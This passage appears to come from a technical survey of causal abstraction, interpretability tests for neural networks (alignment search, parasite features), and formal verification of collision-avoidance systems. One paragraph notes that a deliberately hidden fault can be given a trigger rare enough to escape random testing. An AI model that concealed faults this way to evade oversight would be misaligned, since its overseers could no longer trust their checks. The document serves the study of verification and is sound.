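Rubenstein and colleagues defined a version for probabilistic models, called an exact transformation. For every allowed intervention, applying it to the fine model and then translating the result must give the same probabilities for the coarse variables as translating the intervention and applying it to the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must also have at least one fine counterpart, so that it can be carried out. If one fine intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation. Exact transformations can be chained, like refinement proofs.

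They also showed that a sum or average can replace its parts in a linear model exactly when every part has the same overall effect. LDL and HDL have effects of 2 and −1 on the risk score, so total cholesterol cannot replace them. If both effects were 2, the risk score would always be twice the total.

### Repairing the definition

Beckers and Halpern (2018) found in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the definition of an exact transformation also covers pairs of models that nobody would call abstractions of each other. They tightened the definition in steps, each in response to a counterexample.

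A model of cholesterol and a model of a traffic light are unrelated, but each can be an exact transformation of the other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and each model is certain to be in one particular state. One map sends every cholesterol state to that one traffic-light state, and the equivalent map works in the other direction. The models agree only because the probabilities are convenient. Beckers and Halpern therefore required agreement for every probability distribution over the fine model's exogenous values, which amounts to requiring the equation above to hold case by case. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that the criticism does not affect its own framework, which imposes agreement under interventions separately from the probabilities.

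Another fault was that modellers could translate interventions however they liked. For example, two models might describe the same pair of lamps. In one, lamp 1 controls lamp 2, and the only allowed interventions set lamp 1. In the other, the lamps are independent, and the only allowed interventions set both lamps to the same value. If we translate "set lamp 1 to on" as "set both lamps to on", and likewise for off, the results always agree. Each model then counts as an abstraction of the other, although lamp 1 affects lamp 2 in only one of them.

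Beckers and Halpern remedy this by deriving the translation of interventions from the map on states, τ. They apply τ to every fine state compatible with an intervention. If the results are exactly the coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention, that coarse intervention is the translation. For example, setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 translates to setting the total to 200. Setting LDL to 150 alone has no translation, because it leaves HDL open and the total could be anything from 150 upwards.

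They also required every coarse state to come from at least one fine state. Otherwise a modeller could add a coarse variable with no fine counterpart and make up its effects. A coarse model that meets all these requirements is a τ-abstraction of the fine one.

A strong τ-abstraction has to support every intervention on the coarse variables, and every fine intervention that has a translation. Some useful models don't meet this requirement. Suppose the fine variables are an object's mass, speed and height, and the coarse ones are its kinetic and potential energy. At 1 kilogram, 1 metre per second and 1 metre, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81 joules. Doubling the mass doubles both. But a 2-kilogram object can have any combination of energies, given the right speed and height, so the translation rule turns "set the mass to 2 kilograms" into "do nothing", which wrongly implies that the energies don't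 change. The energy model is still useful if the allowed interventions set all three fine variables together.

Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction, a kind of strong abstraction, to be the most common in practice. In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine variables, and the modeller drops any left over. Total cholesterol groups its variables in this way, but that alone does not make it an abstraction. Intervening on the fine variables and then summarising the outcome must also give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the coarse variables.

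### Allowing for error

Few scientific models would pass an exact test. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific. Other researchers had reduced detailed maps of wind and sea temperature to one coarse variable each, and the coarse model predicted the effect of wind on temperature only approximately.

Beckers and colleagues measure the error of a coarse model by the largest distance between the ends of the two routes, over all allowed interventions and exogenous values. If the allowed ways to reach a total of 200 have an LDL between 100 and 150, the best single prediction of the risk score is 175, which can be wrong by up to 75. If any mixture is allowed, the score can be anywhere from −200 to 400, so the best prediction can be wrong by up to 300.

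The worst case may be unrealistic. Someone who sets a thermostat to 70 °F does not expect the heater to make one corner of the room very hot and leave the rest freezing, even if the average is 70 °F. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an expected error, which weights each way of carrying out an intervention by its probability. Suppose that 90 per cent of the diets that lead to a total of 200 give an LDL of 150, and the rest give 100. A prediction of 250 then has an expected error of 15. Like the guarantees for typical gas molecules, this guarantee depends on where the states come from, and a new diet could invalidate it even if the patients' biology stayed the same.

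An abstraction map can also magnify errors in the fine model. If a coarse variable is the sum of a thousand readings and the fine model overestimates each reading by 1, the sum will be too high by 1,000.

### Why matching observations is not enough

All these definitions compare two known models, but in practice the fine model is usually unknown, and researchers want to learn a coarse model from data. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) use a hypothetical cancer drug, given in two doses, to show how this can go wrong.

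Half the patients are rich. The drug works only for them, and only if they take both doses, in which case 90 per cent recover. Everyone else has a 10 per cent chance. Rich patients are also much more likely to take both doses. Of all patients, 32 per cent are rich and take both, and 2 per cent are poor and take both. Among patients who take both doses, the share who recover is therefore

(0.32 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1)/0.34 ≈ 0.853.

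The coarse model drops wealth and merges the doses into one variable, "treated", which is true only for patients who took both. It reproduces every observable frequency of treatment and recovery exactly. But it also predicts that 85.3 per cent would recover if doctors gave both doses to everyone, when the true figure is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

This error has a different cause from the error in the cholesterol example. The model fails because it leaves out wealth, which affects both treatment and recovery. The intervention is not ambiguous, since "treated" has only one meaning at the fine level. A randomised trial would solve this problem by breaking the link between wealth and treatment, but it would not solve the problem with cholesterol.

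Xia and Bareinboim separate three kinds of claim that a model can make:

- what people will observe;
- what will happen after an intervention;
- what would have happened to the same individuals if something had been different.

The drug model is sound for claims about observations but not for claims about interventions, so this case depends on the second of the three questions about soundness, whether the property carries down. The abstract causal hierarchy theorem shows more generally that agreement between a coarse and a fine model on one kind of claim does not guarantee agreement on the kinds further down the list, unless the modeller adds causal assumptions. More observational data would not help, because the drug model already fits all the observations perfectly.

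The extra assumptions usually take the form of a diagram showing which variables may affect which. Xia and Bareinboim train neural networks to fit the data while following such a diagram, then use them to calculate the effects of interventions when the data and diagram determine those effects. If the diagram is wrong, the answers may be wrong. A coarse variable can also cause errors if it groups together things that have different effects. For example, five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein each contain 20 calories, so a model of diet and body weight that records only calories treats them as the same meal, which is sound only if they affect weight in the same way.

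### A common language for the definitions

By 2026 the literature contained many related definitions, with no agreement about which to use when. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring most of them under one scheme with category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They treat a model as a set of components joined by wires, and a query as anything a user might ask of it, such as the distribution of the outputs after an intervention. If Q_L and Q_H are corresponding queries on the fine and coarse models, the rule is

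τ(Q_L(x)) = Q_H(τ(x)) for every fine input x,

where τ translates both inputs and outputs. Exact transformations, constructive abstractions and Xia and Bareinboim's version all follow from this rule with different choices of queries.

The scheme also distinguishes two ways of matching queries. An upward abstraction maps a specific fine intervention, such as "LDL 150, HDL 50", to its coarse counterpart. A downward abstraction maps a coarse query, such as the effect of setting the total to any given value, to the fine variables to set. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is usually more fundamental, even though most published definitions use the upward one.

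Lorenz and Tull's main new definition is stricter than a constructive abstraction. It requires the coarse and fine models to agree on the results of queries, and also requires each coarse mechanism to match its own arrangement of fine mechanisms. This resembles abstract interpretation, which also establishes soundness one operation at a time. Lorenz and Tull worked out which groupings of variables allow such a match, but they leave open how often real examples qualify. Because the scheme does not depend on ordinary probability, it also covers quantum circuits, which might let researchers explain a quantum program with an ordinary causal model.

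### Testing the tests

Checking whether a causal abstraction is sound under these definitions means trying interventions, and there are usually too many to try them all. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor whose every part they could observe, and failed to recover how it was organised. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the methods for checking abstractions, using systems for which experts already agree on the right coarse description.

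They simulated ten systems and paired each with a coarse description. The pairs included a gas of interacting particles with the gas laws, individual predators and prey with equations for their populations, transistor voltages with logic gates, and the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, with its instruction set. They also built wrong descriptions of each system, then compared more than thirty metrics that score how well a coarse description fits. Some metrics compare outputs or how sensitive the outputs are to each input, while others measure information or compare the effects of interventions.

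Their own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, is the average distance between the results of the two routes over randomly chosen interventions. Leaving a variable out of the coarse description amounts to claiming that it makes no difference. The metric also tests this claim by setting the omitted variables, which they call unmapped, to random values in the fine model while changing nothing in the coarse one. If the coarse description is right, the results still agree.

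The hardest tests were six small models with deliberate faults:

| Fault in the coarse description | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| It omits a food supply that affects the number of prey | Changing the food supply |
| It omits a backup path that acts only when two unmapped variables differ | Changing those two variables |
| It has the wrong intermediate value, and a later error cancels the mistake | Checking or setting the intermediate value |
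| It treats a side effect as a cause of the output | Setting the side effect |
| It is wrong about a state that never occurs naturally | Forcing the system into that state |
| It omits the effect of an intermediate variable on the output | Setting the intermediate variable |

The side-effect case shows why comparing outputs fails. In the fine model, an input x produces m = 2x + 1 and, separately, y = 3x + 2. In the faulty description, m produces y = 1.5m + 0.5. Both give the same m and y for every x. When x is 1, for example, m is 3 and y is 5. But if someone sets m to 5 while x stays at 1, the true y is still 5 and the faulty description predicts 8.

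Only the Causal Abstraction Error, Méloux and colleagues' own metric, detected all six faults. None of the metrics based on outputs, sensitivity or information detected the faults consistently, which is unsurprising because the team designed them to be invisible without the right intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy, a causal test popular for neural networks, detected two. When the team removed the check on unmapped variables from the Causal Abstraction Error, it missed the food-supply and backup-path faults. In the backup-path model, the output is on if m is on or if exactly one of the unmapped variables a and b is on. Intervening on m alone cannot reveal this while a and b stay equal.

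Only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and a network of genes, have any unmapped variables, so the other eight provide no evidence for checking them. The case for the check rests mainly on the two small models built to need it. The reasoning behind it is still sound, because a test that never changes a variable cannot show that the variable is harmless. However, in the model with the unreachable state, the check made the fault harder to detect, because the random changes sometimes disturbed the correct description as well.

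### How many interventions are enough?

For most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to tell the right description from a wrong one. That number depends on how often the wrong description gives a wrong answer. If it fails on a fraction p of interventions, the chance that n independent trials all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this below 5 per cent, n has to be about 3/p when p is small:

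| Share of interventions that reveal the error | Trials for a 95 per cent chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Méloux and colleagues confirmed the pattern on small neural networks that rank the items in a list. Their faulty description was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which happens in 1/ℓ of random lists of length ℓ. As they lengthened the lists from 2 items to 15, the number of interventions needed rose linearly, at about 2.5ℓ. This number depends on how rare the error is and not on the size of the network, which is encouraging for testing large systems.

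Random sampling is less encouraging for safety, where rare errors can matter most. Thirty trials have only a 3 per cent chance of finding an error that occurs once in a thousand interventions. A well-designed synchroniser on a chip fails so rarely that nobody could find the fault by random sampling, and engineers know about it only because they have a theory of how it arises. Someone who deliberately hides a fault can also make its trigger as rare as they like. A low Causal Abstraction Error is therefore statistical evidence about the interventions the tester sampled, and proves nothing about the others.

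Suppose one description abstracts the transistors of a processor, and a second description abstracts the first. The error of the second description as an abstraction of the transistors is at most the sum of the errors of the two steps, so errors of 0.02 and 0.03 give a total of at most 0.05. This bound holds for a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and only if the tester samples interventions consistently at all the levels.

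Méloux and colleagues list several problems they did not solve. All their coarse models are deterministic, and they did not test claims about what would have happened to the same individual under the same chance events. Their choice of systems and faults is also open to debate. Because every fine model was a simulation, the results cannot show that a simulated gas or processor matches a real one.

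The most serious gap is that the metric scores an already chosen coarse model and abstraction map, and a sufficiently complicated map can make a bad explanation pass. Requiring separate groups of variables and disturbing the unmapped ones makes this harder but does not prevent it. The problem is worst for neural networks, where researchers often search for the map by computer.

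## Explaining a neural network as a simpler algorithm

Anyone can read the numbers that make up a neural network, but they don't reveal what the network will do on a new input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, therefore look for a simple algorithm that describes what happens inside. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, suggest that finding one could provide guarantees about how a network will behave. The safety argument would be:

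1. The network implements algorithm A.
2. Algorithm A is safe.
3. Therefore the network is safe.

If A is short, an engineer can check the second premise, that A is safe, by reading A. The first premise, that the network implements A, depends on what "implements" means. Suppose a network controls a valve and must open it only if two operators have both given permission (p and q). Algorithm A is "open if p and q are both true". If "implements" means only that the network agreed with A on every tested input, the conclusion does not follow, because the network may behave differently on the next input. If it means that the network agrees with A on every possible input, the conclusion follows for any safety property about outputs, but a large network has too many possible inputs to test.

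Interpretability researchers hope to show that the network reaches its answers by the same steps as algorithm A. Evidence about those steps on a sample of inputs could then support predictions about other inputs, just as someone who knows how a calculator adds can trust it with sums nobody has tried. But the network's internal numbers aren't labeled, so researchers need a map from them to A's variables. Whether a match is evidence that the network follows A's steps depends on which maps the researchers allow.

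### Swapping a value between two runs

The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. She then repeats the base run with one part of the network's internal state set to its value from the source run. She makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares its final answer with the network's.

A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues can serve as the valve controller. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for permission and 0 for refusal, and it has two neurons:

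h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network opens the valve if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both operators agree and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is right on all four inputs.

To test whether h₁ stores the first operator's permission, p, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, p comes from the source and q from the base. Both are true, so the valve should open. But when the researcher swaps h₁ in the network, the valve stays shut:

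| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | shut |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | open |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | shut |
| Base with y₁ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | open |

The last row uses different coordinates. Each neuron mixes the two permissions, and rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates them:

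y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁, y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂.

If the researcher swaps y₁ and then rotates back, the network does what the algorithm predicts. An alignment map is a function, like this rotation, that converts the neurons' values into coordinates that match the algorithm's variables. It has to be invertible so that the researcher can change one coordinate and convert the result back into neuron values.

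Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. It is 100 per cent with the rotation. The wrong map can still score fairly high, since using the original neurons gives 15 out of 16, or about 94 per cent, for each variable, although neither neuron stores either permission.

### Finding the map by training

For a large network, nobody can guess the right rotation. Geiger and colleagues find it by distributed alignment search, which works as follows:

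1. Freeze the trained network and write down a candidate algorithm.
2. Choose base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to compute the answer that each swap should give.
3. Rotate the network's internal state, swap the coordinates assigned to a variable, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's, and repeat.

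This search changes only the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the method also assigns some leftover coordinates to activity that is supposed to be irrelevant to the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that had learned to answer whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, (w = x) = (y = z). They compared three algorithms, each of which solves the task but stores something different on the way:

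| What the algorithm stores | Best score with a learned rotation | Best score with whole neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 100% | 73% |
| Only whether w = x | 99% | 64% |
| The identity of the first object | 55% | 54% |

Guessing scores about 50 per cent. The low scores in the last row show that a rotation does not fit everything. However, Geiger and colleagues measured these scores on the same swaps they had used to train the rotations.

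They also tried the method on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The search failed on small networks, but the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large random network has more accidental structure for the search to exploit.

A perfect score can still mislead a reader about what the network stores. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second search split this variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The network was therefore storing the two words at that point, and had not necessarily computed the relation between them. In the network that compared objects, by contrast, the stored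 equality could not be split this way.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that a perfect score on every variable indicates that each possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues point out that the score measures only the final output, so the intermediate variables could still be wrong.

### With a free choice of map, every algorithm fits

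A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions in the space of its internal states. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks generally do this. It has known exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The definition of causal abstraction does not require straight directions, so a researcher might reasonably allow curved maps as well.

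Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different internal states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
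- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The assumptions are mild. The team proved that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies but seems to hold in practice.

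The valve network shows how the proof works. We can number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and choose a map that gives the internal state for input k the coordinates (k, k). Replacing the first coordinate for base input 2 with the one for source input 4 produces (4, 2). No input produces this pair, so the map can convert it back into any internal state that no input produces.

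If the algorithm stores p, the valve should open after this swap, so we choose an internal state whose sum is above 1.8. Another correct algorithm stores whether p and q are equal, and opens the valve if they are equal and p is true. After the same swap, it takes "equal" from the source and a false p from the base, so the valve should stay shut and we choose a state whose sum is below 1.8. If we do this for every mixed pair, the map becomes a lookup table of the chosen algorithm's answers, and both algorithms get a perfect score on the same two neurons.

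A perfect score with an unrestricted map therefore provides no information beyond the fact that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs. The theorem already assumes this fact, so a safety argument that relies on the score is circular.

The theorem proves only that such maps exist. To test whether training can find them, Sutter, Minder and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. On the task of comparing pairs of objects, linear maps had scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored the equalities. The more flexible map scored nearly perfectly in every layer. Even a network with random weights scored over 80 per cent. The algorithm that stores the first object's identity still scored only about 50 per cent, probably because the map was too small to learn it.

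They then used Pythia, a family of language models, to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The algorithm stores who is giving and then names the other person. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet the flexible map reached 100 per cent on models of every size when their weights were still random. None of those models could do the task, so at least part of the ability must have come from the map.

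The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers can miss variables the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but can find variables it does not use if they allow sufficiently flexible ones. They have no principled way to choose a level of flexibility between the two.

### An earlier argument about illusions

Restricting the search to linear maps does not remove the problem entirely. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that requires two directions in the space of internal states. Values along the first direction differ between inputs but have no effect on the output. The second direction can change the output but is dormant on ordinary inputs. Swapping values along a direction halfway between the two uses the difference in the first to activate the second, so the output changes as if the network had used the first.

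Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied the same year that such a result is not necessarily an illusion. A genuine variable may lie at an angle to the directions that affect later layers, so part of it will have no effect. Atticus Geiger, lead author of the alignment search paper, co-wrote both the reply and the paper it answered.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave the critics a better example. In English, verbs agree with their subjects in number, not gender, so "the man" and "the woman" both take "is". The paper proposed a nonsensical algorithm in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A competent language model does not follow this rule, but it can still pass the test.

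Suppose we add one neuron to a model that handles verbs correctly. The neuron's value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose also that another direction controls the verb, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The state for "the man" is then (−1, −1) and the state for "the woman" is (1, −1).

With a linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the base state b, given a source state s, to

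b + (r·(s − b))w,

where r is the direction in which the map reads the difference between the two states, and w is the direction in which it writes the change. Let r = (1, 0), which reads only gender, and w = (1, 1), which changes both numbers. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the result is

(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1).

The verb becomes plural, and gender appears to control it. The map created this connection, since the gender neuron is connected to nothing.

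A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. If that direction is halfway between those for gender and verb number, the same swap gives (0, 0), which is on the border between singular and plural. Rotations can therefore produce parasite features, but are less likely to.

Real models don't need an artificial neuron. A parasite feature requires two conditions:

- A discriminating direction separates the inputs into two groups, such as masculine and feminine subjects.
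- A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when someone moves the internal state along it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that if the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each, some linear map makes the network pass the test for an algorithm that connects the two directions. They proved a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions because a rotation cannot amplify the difference between the groups.

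They looked for such features with a map that rotates the whole state and then stretches it within a single plane, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. On the gender rule, this map had strong effects across the layers of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. In Qwen2-1.5B, the map at its best layer made the verb that the false rule predicts about 17 times more likely relative to the other verb, compared with about 8 times for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did just as well as the map, at about 13 times, so rotations may find parasites too.

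The gender rule is a harmless parasite because nobody would believe it. The second case is more worrying because other researchers had seriously proposed its algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. If so, it would store a carry for 27 + 64 = 91 but no carry for 18 + 11 = 29. Replacing the stored value in the first sum with the one from the second should then change the first answer to 81.

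Rotations had failed to find this variable. The slightly more flexible map appeared to find it, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy on sums it had not seen in training. But three further results suggest that it was a parasite:

- The same method could use the carry to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, again with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. No sensible method of addition does this.
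- In the plane that the map used, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine feature, the subject's number in ordinary verb agreement, the two directions could be made to coincide.
- Deleting the plane reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random planes left it at about 99.1 per cent.

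The first result is the most convincing. The deletion test is weaker evidence, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. None of these results rules out a carry variable in Llama, because the model may store one in a form that no linear map can recover.

Applying the definition of a parasite also requires judgement. The two directions must be causally independent in the network's normal operation, a condition that Sutter, Yao and colleagues define only informally. This condition is easy to apply to gender and verb number, but harder to apply when the proposed connection is plausible.

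### How far better tests can help

Alignment search is most convincing when researchers restrict the map. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only late in training, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability. The flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues feel that this result favours linear maps, but admit they cannot justify that intuition formally.

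Testing a map on new data can reveal that it has merely memorised answers. When the researchers trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its score fell sharply. But parasite features can also pass such a test. In another experiment on Llama, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map so that whether a review was about food or entertainment controlled whether the model called it positive or negative. On reviews whose nouns and adjectives were all new, the map still made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. It passed because the two directions are real and work for new words too, even though the connection between them is spurious.

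Researchers can also disturb the parts of the network that the algorithm leaves out, which Méloux and colleagues found necessary on simpler systems. This check works best when the explanation covers the whole computation. If the map covers only the carry, the leftover coordinates also contain the digits, so disturbing them will change the answer whether or not the carry variable is genuine.

Looking for unnatural internal states is another partial check. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* studies swaps that push a network into states it would not reach by itself. But this check can miss a parasite that moves the network into a state it often reaches on other inputs but not on the current one, such as the state for a plural subject.

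*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory behind alignment search, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's internal workings. Interventions rule out many such stories, because an explanation that implies the wrong effects must be at least partly wrong. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that a network must match an algorithm under intervention for the algorithm to explain it faithfully, but that such a match is not sufficient.

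### Which safety claims the evidence supports

High scores on new data directly support claims about control. If setting a coordinate to "no permission" keeps the valve shut in 99 per cent of a large random sample of swaps, engineers can expect about the same rate on similar inputs. This holds even for a parasite feature, because it does change the output.

Monitoring the coordinate to predict the network's behavior requires stronger evidence. A monitor based on the gender parasite would predict a plural verb after "the woman" and be wrong almost every time. Engineers first have to show that the network uses the coordinate in normal operation, for example by deleting it and checking that performance falls.

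A search using rotations found no carry variable in a model that adds almost perfectly, so failing to find an unsafe algorithm this way is very weak evidence that the network lacks one.

The original argument has the strictest requirement, because "the valve never opens without both permissions" is a claim about every input. A proof of this claim for the algorithm also covers the network only if the two agree on every input where the algorithm keeps the valve shut. Swaps on a sample of inputs cannot establish this agreement, because they could easily miss a rare exception. For a small enough network, a verifier might prove the claim directly. The guarantee would then come from that proof, and the internal explanation would have helped mainly by suggesting what to prove.

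## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about motion and the system as built

Whether a controller's output, such as "keep going", is safe depends on the vehicle's speed, its distance from the nearest obstacle and what it does next, so proving that the controller never gives a certain output does little to show that the vehicle is safe. Engineers therefore model vehicles as hybrid systems, which alternate between continuous motion, described by differential equations, and discrete decisions, described by a program. The best-known industrial example is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. Researchers proved theorems about a hybrid model of ACAS X, then compared them with the advice in the system's tables.

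### A proof about braking

A driverless cart travels towards a wall at speed v, and d is its distance from the wall. Every T seconds its controller decides either to keep the speed or to brake until the cart stops. Braking reduces the speed by b every second, so the cart needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. It can't react between decisions, so the controller uses this rule: keep the speed only if

d ≥ vT + v²/(2b).

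To prove that the cart never hits the wall, we need an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every decision and every stretch of motion, and excludes a collision. The condition d ≥ v²/(2b) works:

- If the cart keeps its speed, it uses up at most vT metres before the next decision, and the rule ensures that v²/(2b) metres remain.
- If it brakes for t seconds, d falls by vt − bt²/2. The stopping distance becomes (v − bt)²/(2b), which is smaller than before by exactly the same amount.
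- Since v²/(2b) is never negative, neither is d.

Take v = 20 metres per second, b = 5 and T = 1. The cart needs 40 metres to stop and 60 to postpone braking by a second:

| Time | Distance from wall | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 85 m | Keep speed |
| 1 s | 65 m | Keep speed |
| 2 s | 45 m | Brake, and stop 5 m from the wall |

A designer who forgot the delay might let the cart continue whenever it had at least 40 metres left. A cart 45 metres from the wall would then keep its speed, start braking at 25 metres and hit the wall at about 12 metres per second.

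Differential dynamic logic, developed by André Platzer, expresses such theorems in the form

start → [(decide; move)*] safe.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean that "safe" holds after every possible run. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

ACAS X tells a pilot to climb, descend or limit a climb or descent when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its predecessor, TCAS, applies hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X instead looks up a score for each possible advisory in a large table. The system's designers computed the scores by working backwards in time from possible collisions, with a heavy penalty for a collision and a light one for disturbing the pilot.

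The table was too large to verify directly, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out independently of the table where each advisory would be safe. They define a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In their model, the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed. The pilot may take several seconds to react, then accelerates at no less than a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed.

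Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Once the pilot reacts, the aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the advisory must come at least 8.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot was starting a descent when the advisory came, and the aircraft accelerates downwards at a third of gravity during the delay, the necessary warning rises to about 17 seconds.

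The safe region for an advisory contains the intruder positions from which no permitted response leads to a near-collision. It serves the same purpose as the cart's stopping distance. Jeannin and colleagues proved that if the encounter starts in a safe region, and the system issues only advisories whose safe regions contain the current state, no near-collision occurs. Their theorem is consistent with Lamport's argument that some starting position always leads to a collision, because the theorem excludes unsafe starts and allows advisories to change instantly.

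The original work described each region in two ways and proved the descriptions equivalent. One refers to every future moment, which suits the proof, and the other is a set of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the safety theorem from the first form to the second by a refinement proof. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) derives the inequalities automatically and reports that the original work took hundreds of hours of human effort.

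### Where the table and the theorem disagreed

Each run either contains a near-collision or does not, so a proof that no run of the model contains one also covers any system whose behaviour the model allows. The remaining question about dynamics was whether the table's advice stayed within the safe regions. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked all 648,591,384,375 states in the table of a development version. Assuming a 3-second delay, they found about 15 billion states, or 2.3 per cent, in which the table's advisory failed this check although another would have passed. The other 97.7 per cent includes states in which no advisory passed. Neither figure is a probability of an accident, because the table does not list states in proportion to how often they occur in flight.

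Some disagreements revealed bad advice. In one, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. If the pilot had done nothing, the aircraft would have passed about 1,000 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who levelled off at once would have passed within about 67 feet of the intruder vertically, 22 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the designers began correcting. They had also found this kind of behaviour independently in simulations.

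Many other disagreements were false alarms. The first theorem requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it for ever, whereas ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. After its designers objected, Jeannin and colleagues also accepted advisories that a later one could still correct, which they call "safeable". The ranges below cover different assumptions about delay and acceleration:

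| Test for an advisory | States checked | Failed, but another advisory passed | No advisory passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed for ever | 196 billion | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Safe, or correctable later | 648 billion | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

The remaining failures are more serious. In one, both aircraft were descending, the intruder was 300 feet higher and descending faster, and the table's advisory was to maintain the descent. ACAS X can request a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, but the intruder was descending at 3,000. By the time a second advisory took effect, neither climbing nor descending could guarantee separation. An immediate instruction to climb would have avoided the conflict. Failing the test does not prove that a collision would follow, because passing it is sufficient but not necessary for safety.

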